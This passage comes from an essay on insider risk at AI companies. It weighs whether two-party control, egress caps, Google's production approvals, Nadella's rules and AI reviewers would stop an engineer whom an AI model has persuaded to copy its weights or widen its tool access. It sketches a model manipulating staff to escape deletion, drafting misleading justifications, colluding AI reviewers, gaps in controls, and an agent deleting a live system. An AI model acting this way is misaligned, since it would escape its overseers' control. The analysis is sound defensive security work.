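Other differences favour the model. It may have a year to make its case, during which it learns what the engineer cares about. It also needs to persuade only one of the people with the right permissions, whereas the experiments measured averages. Although the effects fade within months, they would last long enough for someone to copy a file, which takes an evening. Unlike the participants, an employee would know they were talking to an AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

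These considerations are hard to weigh against each other. The results are compatible with a model that could persuade one engineer in twenty or one that would fail to persuade any of a million.

A company could measure whether an AI system can persuade staff to break a rule, much as it tests them with fake phishing emails. Employees who had agreed to occasional unannounced tests would work with an assistant that sometimes argued for breaking a minor rule, such as one against giving it access to a particular folder, which would contain nothing of value. Researchers would compare how many people broke the rule after hearing an argument with how many did so when the assistant merely asked. The results would still not show what people would do when the stakes were high.

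### How small a probability is enough

A company can decide on its access rules without knowing this rate, as long as the rate is above zero and the possible loss is large compared with the cost of the rule. Let p be the yearly chance that a persuaded operator, acting alone, causes the harm, L the resulting loss, r the share of the risk that a rule removes, and c the rule's yearly cost in delay and staff time. On average, the rule saves more than it costs if r × p × L > c, or equivalently if p > c/(rL).

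Suppose that requiring a second approval to copy the weights costs £200,000 a year and removes 90% of the risk, and that losing the weights would cost £1 billion. With these invented figures, the rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of losing the weights this way without it exceeds about 1 in 4,500. If fifty people can copy the weights, that is about a 1 in 225,000 chance per year that any given one of them is persuaded and acts on it. To show with 95% confidence that the chance was lower, the company would have to observe its staff for more than 600,000 person-years without a failure. An experiment that found no effect in a few thousand employees would be reassuring, but it could not justify dropping the rule.

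This reasoning does not justify every precaution against every imaginable disaster, because precautions take work. Most companies rarely copy model weights to a new place, so requiring a second approval adds little work. Tool grants are far more frequent and most could do only modest harm, so the same calculation gives a much higher threshold for requiring a second approval. It may be better for two people to approve a standard set of low-risk tools once than to sign for each grant separately.

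The 90% is probably the least reliable figure in the calculation, because the model may have persuaded the second approver too. But the same rule would also protect the company against thieves, blackmailed employees and stolen passwords, so the danger of persuasion does not have to justify the whole cost.

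## Copying a model: Anthropic's two-party control over weights

Anthropic requires a second person's approval before any employee can access its model weights. It first proposed this practice for all advanced AI developers in *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023). Under the proposal, nobody would have standing access to critical production systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted the practice to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy an advanced model, which is much broader than the weights alone. It argued that large technology companies already worked this way, partly to guard against their own staff, and that even a young AI company could do the same.

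In October 2024 Anthropic published a more detailed but non-binding plan, which is still on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* web page (2026). Staff would get temporary access to weights, with only the permissions their task required. The company also planned research tools that would let people work with a model without touching its weights directly, so that fewer of them would need to request access. It also planned to plant files of fake weights to expose anyone who opened them without authority.

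### How a request works

Two-party control became part of AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, a stricter set of protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed these protections, but could not rule it out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-party control as one of more than 100 new security controls.

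If the engineer from the opening example worked under this system and wanted to reach the weights, she would first have to authenticate with a physical security key, a small device that she plugs in or taps. The key stops someone who has stolen only her password, but it doesn't stop the engineer herself because she has the device.

A persuaded operator would also have to give a justification for her request, which the approver could question and an auditor could compare with what she did afterwards. If she wrote candidly that she wanted to save the model from deletion, her request would presumably fail at once. She might instead write that she needed to debug a server, perhaps in words the model had drafted for her.

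A second person must then authorise the request when she makes it, because a colleague who had signed a general permission months earlier could not ask what she was doing that evening. This approval is the only part of the procedure that can stop a persuaded operator outright. If the colleague agrees, the operator's access ends automatically after a limited period, so she cannot build up old permissions and must convince somebody again next time.

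Anthropic described the benefit mainly as protection against stolen accounts, since an attacker who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights. An approver can often expose such an attacker by phoning the account's owner. When the engineer herself makes the request, the call would only confirm that she made it.

How well the rule would hold against her depends on details that Anthropic has not published, including how long access lasts, whether she can choose her approver, whether he can see what she does once she is in, and who administers the approval software. It also depends on what he is approving. Anthropic described an approval of access, which an engineer may need for ordinary reasons, such as finding out why a server fails to load the weights. If an approved session also let her send files elsewhere, she could truthfully ask for access to repair a server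 and then copy the model, even though her colleague had agreed only to the repair. An organisation can close this gap by requiring a separate approval, which names the destination, whenever somebody moves weights to a new place.

The fourth invariant addresses the risk that someone who can rewrite the approval software alone could avoid needing an approver. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold its weights and security infrastructure, though Claude helps review routine changes. The company also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Most large organisations have such exceptions, and Anthropic deserves some credit for mentioning its own. But an invariant has to hold for the exceptions too, so an outsider would need to know who can use each bypass alone before concluding that no single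 person can copy the weights.

### Limits on outbound data

Even if a colleague approves the wrong request, a cap on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights can slow the copying. Because weights are very large files, the cap gives security staff time to notice a transfer and block it. Anthropic calls these caps egress bandwidth controls. In 2025 it described its own as preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It expected eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected. To introduce the caps, the company had already had to work out what data was leaving its systems and how.

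Anthropic has not published the size of its weights or the limits it sets on transfer speed, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. Copying them out at 100 megabytes a second would take about 5.6 hours, which is less than a night. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take about 23 days.

| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy a compressed version (0.5 terabytes) | Share of the 2 terabytes gone after three days |
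|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours | All |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 14 hours | All |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5.8 days | 13% |

The UK AI Security Institute took roughly three days to notice what its agents were doing on the internet in July 2026. With a similar delay at the lowest limit in the table, 13% of the file would be copied out of the company, which is too little to run the model. However, engineers can often shrink a model by storing each number less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality. If the persuaded engineer did this first, about half of the smaller file would be copied out in three days.

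Automatic expiry makes the cap more effective. If the engineer's access expired after four hours and the transfer stopped with it, she could take 72% of the full file in one session at 100 megabytes a second. At 1 megabyte a second, she could take less than 1% and would need 139 sessions, each with a new approval, to copy the whole file.

A cap must leave room for ordinary traffic. A service that sends text to 100,000 people at once, at 200 bytes a second each, needs 20 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could send out 2 terabytes in about 28 hours. If 1,000 machines share the work, each needs only 20 kilobytes a second, and a thief using one of them would need more than three years. It therefore makes sense to limit each machine separately and to monitor the total for signs that somebody is using many machines at once.

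Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the data out of the building, and 2 terabytes fits on a pocket-sized drive. They also fail if the engineer administers the network and can raise the limit or silence the alarm. In 2025 Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, early discussions had made the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It still built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its work, but put little effort into the accompanying physical security. In October it said it planned to run some systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

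### The insiders whom the 2025 standard left out

The persuaded engineer would have had to follow all of these procedures, but Anthropic did not promise that ASL-3, the standard they belonged to, would protect the weights from her. Under ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and some of its own employees. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insider risk, which comes from people with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. It put sophisticated insider risk, which comes from people who have persistent access or can request time-limited access, out of scope.

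The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access, not skill or planning. A junior engineer who is allowed to request a two-hour session counts as a sophisticated insider, while a skilled hacker in the sales department counts as a basic one. A persuaded operator who has access to the weights, or can request it, is therefore in the excluded group, however naive she is. So is everyone else who is entitled to use the approval system, because it grants time-limited access.

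The exclusion left every control in place. The engineer would still have needed her key, her reason and her colleague's approval, and these might well have stopped her. But Anthropic did not commit to showing that they would. If an auditor had found that she could bypass the approval, the company could have replied that the standard did not cover her.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change in terms of the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. The first was that many people might use an unguarded model to help them make weapons, such as biological ones. Anthropic thought these people were more likely to get past a model's safeguards with a jailbreak (a cleverly written prompt) than to obtain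 stolen weights, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. The second danger was that AI systems able to do AI research might sabotage the company from within, which generally does not require stealing weights.

These reasons are sensible for the dangers they address, but they don't cover an AI system that persuades an employee to take its weights. The small number of employees capable of stealing the weights is less reassuring when a persuasive system talks to all of them every day than when the worry is that one of them might decide to steal on their own. An AI system that recruits an engineer also differs from one that sabotages the company autonomously, and in this case the whole purpose is to steal the weights.

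### The dispute over staff at cloud providers

Claude also runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff can physically reach machines that hold its weights. On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the internet forum LessWrong, argued there that the company was probably violating its own policy. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of the cloud companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights without much difficulty.

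Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud. Habryka asked whether this held even if a cloud company's executives supported the theft. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the 14 May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also said the policy excluded this threat, and doubted that executives would approve such a theft at current AI capabilities.

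Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka had asked several people, and none of them thought the word covered the staff of another company. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported him. He said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and he believed most of them worked at Anthropic. He could not explain why the policy referred instead to access to systems that process weights.

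Habryka replied that this narrower reading revived his original objection. A data-centre manager who could reach the machines, but had no authority over the weights, would no longer count as a sophisticated insider. The exclusion would not apply to him, so Anthropic would have promised protection against an espionage team he helped. Karnofsky thought such a person would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, though he wasn't confident. They did not resolve the disagreement, but Karnofsky said he would press for a clearer policy.

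Another participant defended the cloud companies by describing Nitro, the system on which Amazon runs its customers' software. Amazon designed it so that no employee can access customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. He also noted that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand physical attacks.

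Habryka put the chance that one of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year at only about 6%, and he did not consider Anthropic reckless. His main concern was whether its policy meant anything. His scenario is less relevant to persuasion than a design like Nitro's, because it involves an espionage team backed by an executive, and a two-person rule is not guaranteed to stop a group. If the machine really gives no employee a way in, a lone technician whom an AI system has persuaded cannot get in either, however good his intentions towards the model. An organisation that wants to know whether one person can copy its weights must therefore check the staff of every company that hosts them, whether or not it calls those people insiders.

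One reader of the exchange noted that hackers typically break in by taking over an insider's account. So if the exclusion covers many of a company's technical staff, the company may struggle to show that it is protected even against the criminals its standard includes.

### What Anthropic's 2026 documents say about insiders

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the latest version took effect on 8 July. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons.

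Anthropic's recommendations for the industry address insiders with access to weights once AI could replace all of a company's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The developer should then be able to argue convincingly that its models would give little help towards a catastrophe, even to malicious staff and other insiders "with maximal levels of access". This would probably require controls or monitoring that bind everyone, including the most privileged technical staff and the chief executive, because a rule is weak if the chief executive can set it aside. The recommendation therefore covers the people whom the 2025 standard excluded.

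Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own. If it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of its competitors in building such a model, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument of this kind. If all the leading competitors could already make one, it would match their overall level of protection. It says the recommendations serve as a guide for its planning in other circumstances.

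They also fit a thief better than a persuaded operator. The policy discusses malicious employees separately from models that might deceive or manipulate people. "Other insiders" could include an engineer who acts in good faith, but Anthropic does not discuss a model that manipulates an insider with maximal access.

Anthropic's plans depend more on watching insiders than on restricting them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), as updated on 19 October, sets a goal of "eyes on everything" by 1 January 2027, which means keeping central records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. By 1 July 2027, the company wants to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements, some of which are secret. These are public goals, not firm commitments. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams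 as soon as early 2027, so the monitoring may be ready in time, but some of the other improvements may not be.

Central records would support the fifth invariant, especially if a refused or unusual request raised an alarm before any weights left. Using the same model that persuaded the engineer, or a closely related one, to search the records would create a risk of common-cause failure. To reduce this risk, the company could have people read a sample of the records, including every request to move weights.

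Anthropic also publishes reports on the dangers of its current models. Its February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 covered threats that came largely from the model's own actions and left out intentional harm by humans. The persuaded engineer falls between these two categories, as she did in the safety case for RobotCorp. In a more general report from the same month, Anthropic listed weight security among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the hacking abilities of AI systems were the largest reason for changes across the August edition, including in its appendix on weight security.

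### RAND's security levels

Anthropic thinks developers of models that could automate research would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The term comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, which sets out five security levels. SL1 should withstand amateurs, SL2 professionals who attack easy targets, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of the most capable states, and SL5 those states' highest-priority operations. To guard against insiders, RAND advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people authorised to access them, and set up a programme to detect insider threats.

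ASL-3 and SL3 have similar names but belong to different scales. RAND includes insiders at SL3, while Anthropic excluded from ASL-3 the insiders who can do the most damage. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on security at AI companies, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. Even if this is right on average, it does not show that any of them could stop an employee with access to the weights, since a company may be strong against outside criminals and weaker against its own staff.

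In a later report, RAND extended the levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas and methods behind a model. These are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Limiting outbound data does little to protect a secret that fits on one page. An AI system trying to escape would still need its weights, but a persuaded operator could do other harm with these insights, for instance by giving them to a rival developer that the system was trying to help.

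### Broad access inside OpenAI

A company may restrict access to its weights and still let most of its staff see much of its other technical work. In November 2026, Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to five people familiar with the company's practices. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain its model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It did not say who can access the weights or whose approval they need, so the article gives no basis for judging whether OpenAI's rule is stronger or weaker than Anthropic's.

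A persuaded operator who can read the code may still find a forgotten account or an unprotected route in it. The size and complexity of the shared repository may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search the repository quickly. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and reached the repository from there. OpenAI thanked the researchers and took steps to prevent similar attacks. One person told Reuters that in August an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

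On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a man then working as an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of planting an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters reported that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for an AI business starting up in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors have not proved these charges, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

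The allegations, as NDTV reports them, do not include persuasion by an AI system or an attempt to reach model weights. If they are true, this was a familiar kind of insider case, and two-party control over weights would not have prevented it, because it does not stop anyone from leaving a recorder in a room. The alleged use of the AI tool is more relevant to access rules. An employee with permission to read thousands of scattered documents will normally read few of them, but an assistant can search them all and assemble an answer in seconds. Companies that apply least privilege to their staff therefore also need to apply it to what an assistant can retrieve for each employee.

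Other AI companies have had leaks and break-ins too. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had charged with stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In late October the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records. In April, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group had reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. The group could use the model, but the account does not suggest it obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out by withdrawing access.

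## Granting tools: Google's production approvals and Microsoft's 2026 rules

Tool grants are easier to overlook than requests to copy weights, because most look like routine maintenance. An engineer adds a line to a configuration file or puts the agent's account in a group, often to finish a job that has stalled for lack of access.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in December 2025 that involved a permission of this kind. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times' account, in which engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system. The agent chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second approval that AWS normally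 requires. Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It says that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that any tool or manual command could have had the same effect, and that the outage affected only a cost-reporting service in one region in China.

Even by Amazon's account, a role had broader permissions than the company intended, and apparently nobody noticed until the agent used it. AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* describes an earlier case in which malicious instructions got into Amazon's coding assistant Q because a credential in a build configuration had too broad a scope.

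### How small grants add up

A reviewer who looks at each request separately can approve several grants that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Suppose an agent can already read a company's code. In March it gets permission to edit a shared settings folder to correct outdated values. In April it gets permission to start a routine job that restarts a service with the settings in that folder. If one of those settings names the program that the service runs, the agent can now run a program of its choice on the company's live servers, although nobody decided to allow that.

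An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs of permissions, and a twenty-first adds 20 more pairs. No reviewer can keep track of these combinations from memory, so each request should at least include a list of what the agent can already do.

Risk also grows with the number of people who have access. In the conference talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) assumed that 14 people share the on-call duty for each service, so a hundred services need 1,400 people with potentially dangerous access. If each has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one such outage is just under 1.4% for a single team and more than 75% for all 1,400. The calculation treats their mistakes as independent. Persuasion may be worse in this respect, because an AI system that finds an argument that works on one engineer can try it on the others.

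### Temporary access and narrow commands at Google

Google has spent years removing its engineers' direct access to production, the live systems that serve its users. It described the resulting rules in a document last updated in June 2024, so some details may have changed. For the services the rules cover, staff no longer belong permanently to the groups that control a service. To join a group temporarily, an eligible engineer must give a business reason and get another authorised person's approval. Membership then ends automatically, typically in less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency.

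Google calls the second approval multi-party authorisation. It is the same kind of check as Anthropic's two-party control over weights, but for running services. It fails if the colleague agrees, and he may agree for reasons unrelated to the request's merits. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter based on Google's experience, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out that an engineer may be reluctant to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or somebody standing over their desk. They write that the system "is of little value" if people cannot comfortably say no. They suggest letting approvers refer a case to the security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit all or some of the approvals.

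Approving a whole login to a server has the same weakness as approving a session with the weights, since the engineer can then do more than she described. Google therefore prefers narrow administrative interfaces, which accept only a few well-defined requests. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a program that sends new settings to a company's web servers. If the program logs in to each server, it can also stop the server for good, start a different program in its place, or read any data within reach. It can do none of these things if the server instead offers a small interface that only receives a settings file, checks it and restarts. The approver can also see the exact file, and the log can record it. The file itself could still be harmful, so Barrett and colleagues also suggest that a system other than the sender sign it first.

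Engineers who cannot predict which commands they will need send them through a "safe proxy", an intermediate program that checks each command against a policy. In a sample policy that Google has published, a member of the administrators' group may run a powerful command only after a member of a separate group of lead administrators approves it. Except in emergencies, the servers refuse administrative commands that do not come through the proxy. Policies can also let harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses, run without approval. Google acknowledges that the policy can contain errors and that an attacker might take over the central proxy machine. The obvious target for a persuaded operator would be the policy file, which is why the fourth invariant matters here.

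### Approval from a second device

For some very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues recommend a further check on a phone that the company has secured more tightly than its ordinary computers. The engineer starts the operation at her desk, the phone shows her what she is about to do, and the operation runs only after she confirms it there. Without this check, an attacker who controls many of the company's desktop computers could send a request from one and approve it from another.

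The phone check would also help against an AI agent that uses an engineer's computer without her knowledge, as long as the agent doesn't control the phone. Like Anthropic's security key, it doesn't protect against an engineer who agrees with the agent, so Barrett and colleagues recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

### Reviewed code and its exceptions

An engineer who may not touch a live service might still change the program it runs. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the company guards against this. Most code needs approval from at least one engineer other than its author. A build system, which the staff who request builds cannot alter, then turns the code into a runnable program and attaches a signed certificate showing which source code went into it. When someone asks to start the program, Borg, the system that starts and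 manages programs across Google's data centres, checks the certificate against the service's policy. It refuses if the certificate does not meet the policy, even if the person asking is otherwise authorised to start programs.

The same rules cover configuration, and changes to a service's policy are code changes that need review. A second person would therefore have to review a tool grant written into a configuration file before it took effect. Options set when starting the program also need review by default, so an engineer cannot use them to add the grant alone.

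Google Cloud also rolls out changes to access lists in stages, as it does with new software, and compares a small group of updated servers with the rest. This catches changes that cause faults, but it is unlikely to reveal a grant that is too broad, because such a grant usually breaks nothing. The human reviewer remains the main defence against overly broad grants.

The system has gaps that matter for AI companies. Services without access to sensitive data may run under looser policies, and a few others have approved exceptions. Google also says that human review before release does not suit some work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code". It uses other controls for that work but does not describe them. At a company that builds AI models, much of the important code may fall into this category. A daily check looks for running programs that break the current policy, but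 it notifies the service's owners, and the persuaded operator may be one of them.

### Emergency access at Google

In an emergency, a developer can set a flag that lets unreviewed code run. She must give a reason, and the system stores a copy of the code and alerts both the team that owns the service and the central security team. Google does not mention a second approval in its description of the flag. For its foundational services, such as identity and access management, Google says that nobody can act alone even in an emergency. The one exception is when the approval systems have locked everyone out. One person may then log in to a machine alone, using a key that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the company records the whole session. This exception may break the fourth invariant, depending on how many people it takes to retrieve the key, which Google does not specify.

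Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get round many tools that record what someone types during a session, and that even a complete transcript can be hard to audit. They recommend restricting emergency access to the team responsible for keeping services running and having that team review each use, for example at its weekly meeting. Team members know the work well enough to notice when someone repeatedly uses the emergency route to reach something they don't need. But if an AI system has been talking to the whole team, this review could fail along with the approvals, so it seems sensible for the central security team to read the records too.

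### What Google's figures measure

Google estimates that it could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated if every change to production had come from automation, passed a software check or used an audited emergency route. Czapiński and Wolafka write that Google set criteria for which outages counted, examined a sample of its reports on past outages, and extrapolated the result to the rest. They say the savings were well above the cost of adopting the rules but give no amounts.

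This is a company's estimate of what its own programme could have achieved, and the examples in the talk are mostly typing errors and faulty scripts. The estimate supports the view that preventing accidents can be enough to justify such controls, but it doesn't show how often they have stopped an insider.

Figures on adoption are also incomplete. In *How Google Does It*, Lees and Chuvakin (2025) report that Borg launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week, and call the authorisation check crucial to running securely at that scale. Google requires every service on Borg to have a policy, but a policy can be permissive. The company names several products that use its strictest settings but does not say what share of its services use them.

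According to Lees and Chuvakin, Google at first only monitored violations, and its operations staff spent more of their time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects almost from the start. Similarly, a company that has already given its agents hundreds of permissions could immediately start requiring a second approval for every new agent while it works through the old grants.

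### Nadella's seven rules

Google wrote its rules mainly for human staff and stolen accounts. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed rules for AI models in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* on 10 October 2026. He argues that companies should treat models as they treat powerful employees, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that may recommend a transaction but may not approve or carry it out.

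To achieve this, Nadella would put the controls on what a model can reach outside both the model and the software that organises its work. He traces the idea to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. The table lists his seven rules and how each would affect an engineer whom a model has persuaded to give it a new tool.

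| Rule | What Nadella asks for | Effect on the persuaded engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | No important outcome depends on one model, and no model checks its own work | None |
| Observe everything | Every meaningful action by a model leaves tamper-proof evidence that people can read | Shows how the agent used the tool, but not necessarily who granted it |
| Verifiability | Continuous testing of the whole system, including attacks, failures and changes | May reveal a grant that is too broad |
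| Independent controls | The organisation can decide for itself what a model may access and do | None, since the rule does not say who decides |
| Independent auditability | Validation does not depend on the model under examination | She could still audit her own grant |
| Containment | Assume the model is compromised, and let an authorised person stop it at any time | A colleague can stop the agent afterwards |
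| Incident disclosure | Tell those affected promptly and share which controls failed | Applies only once something has gone wrong |

None of the seven rules restricts who may give a model authority or sets how many people must agree. Nadella mentions "human controls" in general terms, which a company could interpret as requiring two people's approval, but an engineer could grant a tool without anyone else's approval and still comply with every rule. The closest is the auditing rule, under which no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence needed to judge that behaviour. If it also applied to people, it would prevent an engineer from granting a tool and then being the only one to check how the agent uses it.

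The containment rule includes what Nadella calls an emergency brake, which lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task. This fits the principle that one person may restrict a system, but Nadella does not say who may restart the model. If the engineer can restart it alone, a colleague who uses the brake stops it for only a few minutes.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice. It sells AI models and infrastructure to other companies and makes a consumer product, Copilot, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI*. Customers who took Nadella's advice would want several models and a separate layer of controls around them, and a large cloud company is well placed to supply both. That is a reason to check his claims against other evidence, and Google's older rules support many of them. In September, Microsoft's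 AI researchers had also published guidelines against giving models legal personhood or engineering them to escape human control. These guidelines also concern how companies build models and do not cover what a persuaded employee may do with one.

### An agent that asks to change live systems

An AWS team has described an agent that someone might want to give wider access. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) recounts that after an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent wrote a diagnosis and a recommended action in under 14 minutes. The engineer on duty had only to read them and decide. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and Somarouthu says the team can hold the rest for approval.

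Suppose another company has a similar agent, and its engineers almost always accept its recommendations to undo faulty releases. One engineer asks to give the agent write access to the deployment system, the software that puts new versions of programs into service, so that the agent can undo releases itself.

In her request, she names the agent, the service, the reason and a ticket number, and the approval system adds a list of everything the agent can already do. The system also picks the reviewer from a separate group, so she cannot choose a sympathetic colleague. The reviewer sees that general write access would let the agent install any program, although she has asked only for the power to undo releases. He sends the request back and suggests a single command that returns one named service to its previous version. Czapiński and Wolafka point out that an engineer can do harm by restoring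 a version with a known security flaw, so the command should reject any version the security team has withdrawn.

She resubmits the narrower request and he approves it. If she then edits it, his approval should lapse, as approvals do at Google Cloud when an engineer substantially changes code after review.

Google's temporary grants to people typically last less than a day, but daily renewal for an agent that works every night would soon become a formality. Thirty days seems reasonable for one narrow command, while general write access might last an hour with a person watching. Renewal should need the same two people as the original grant, or the operator could extend it indefinitely on her own.

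The agent should use the new command through its own account. If it uses the operator's account, it inherits all of the operator's permissions, as reportedly happened at AWS, and nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. AWS has since previewed separate identities for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

The log records the original request, the reviewer's refusal, the approved version and every use of the command, in storage that neither the engineer nor the reviewer can edit. After the 30 days, someone who took no part in the decision reviews the log. Each use carries a ticket number, so a program can check that it matches a real alarm on the right service. Barrett and colleagues recommend this kind of check to make large audits manageable. If the agent undid four releases and only three match an alarm, the auditor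 asks about the fourth. If the agent never used the command, the company lets the permission expire.

Suppose the agent had persuaded the engineer that it needed general write access to protect itself from an update. She could invent a better reason, but the reviewer would still see that she was asking for the power to install anything. She could declare an emergency, which would alert the security team at once. Or she could leave the agent's permissions alone and type the commands it dictates to her. No rule about tool grants would prevent that, so the deployment system has to require a second approval for her own risky commands too.

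### AI systems as reviewers

Waiting for a colleague is one of the main drawbacks of these rules, and an AI reviewer could respond within seconds at any hour. In 2025, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Claude also sped up checks of minor updates to already approved changes. The company said its new protections for code did not significantly slow its engineers, but gave no figure for the time Claude saved.

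At Google Cloud, language models suggest improvements while engineers write code, but a person other than the author must approve the change. SLSA's *Source*, part of an open specification that includes key ideas from Google's system, defines the "trusted person" who may approve changes as a human. A "trusted robot" may act only in contexts that the organisation has explicitly defined, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. The last condition is a useful test for any AI reviewer, because an engineer who can edit the reviewer's instructions can in effect approve her own changes.

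People also review AI work less thoroughly than such rules suggest. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which only 48% said they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it. The company behind the survey sells a code-scanning tool, so it benefits from concern about unchecked code.

If a company makes 30 tool grants a week and each waits two hours for a person, replacing that person with an AI reviewer would save nearly 60 hours of waiting. But the company would lose independence between its reviewers. Suppose it uses two AI reviewers, and each wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are unrelated, both will approve 1% of such requests. If half of each reviewer's errors come from a shared weakness, both will approve about 5%. Two copies of one model that read the same request will tend to make the same errors, so the figure approaches 10%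 and the second copy catches almost nothing that the first misses.

These invented numbers also apply only if the mistakes are honest. If the model that persuaded the engineer also reviews her request, it may approve the request because the access would serve its own aim. Two copies of a model could cooperate without communicating, since the same training could have given them the same aim. A related model, such as an earlier version from the same developer, could share some of that aim, and the company might be unable to tell how much. A model from another developer is safer, which is a good argument for Nadella's rule on diversity, but he also warns that a company can end up with one opaque model monitoring another.

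Unlike a human colleague, an AI reviewer is not embarrassed by a manager standing beside the desk. A company can use this advantage without relying on the AI's approval by letting the AI reject a tool grant or hold it for questions, while still requiring a human to approve it. A faulty or disloyal AI reviewer could then delay a grant but not make one.

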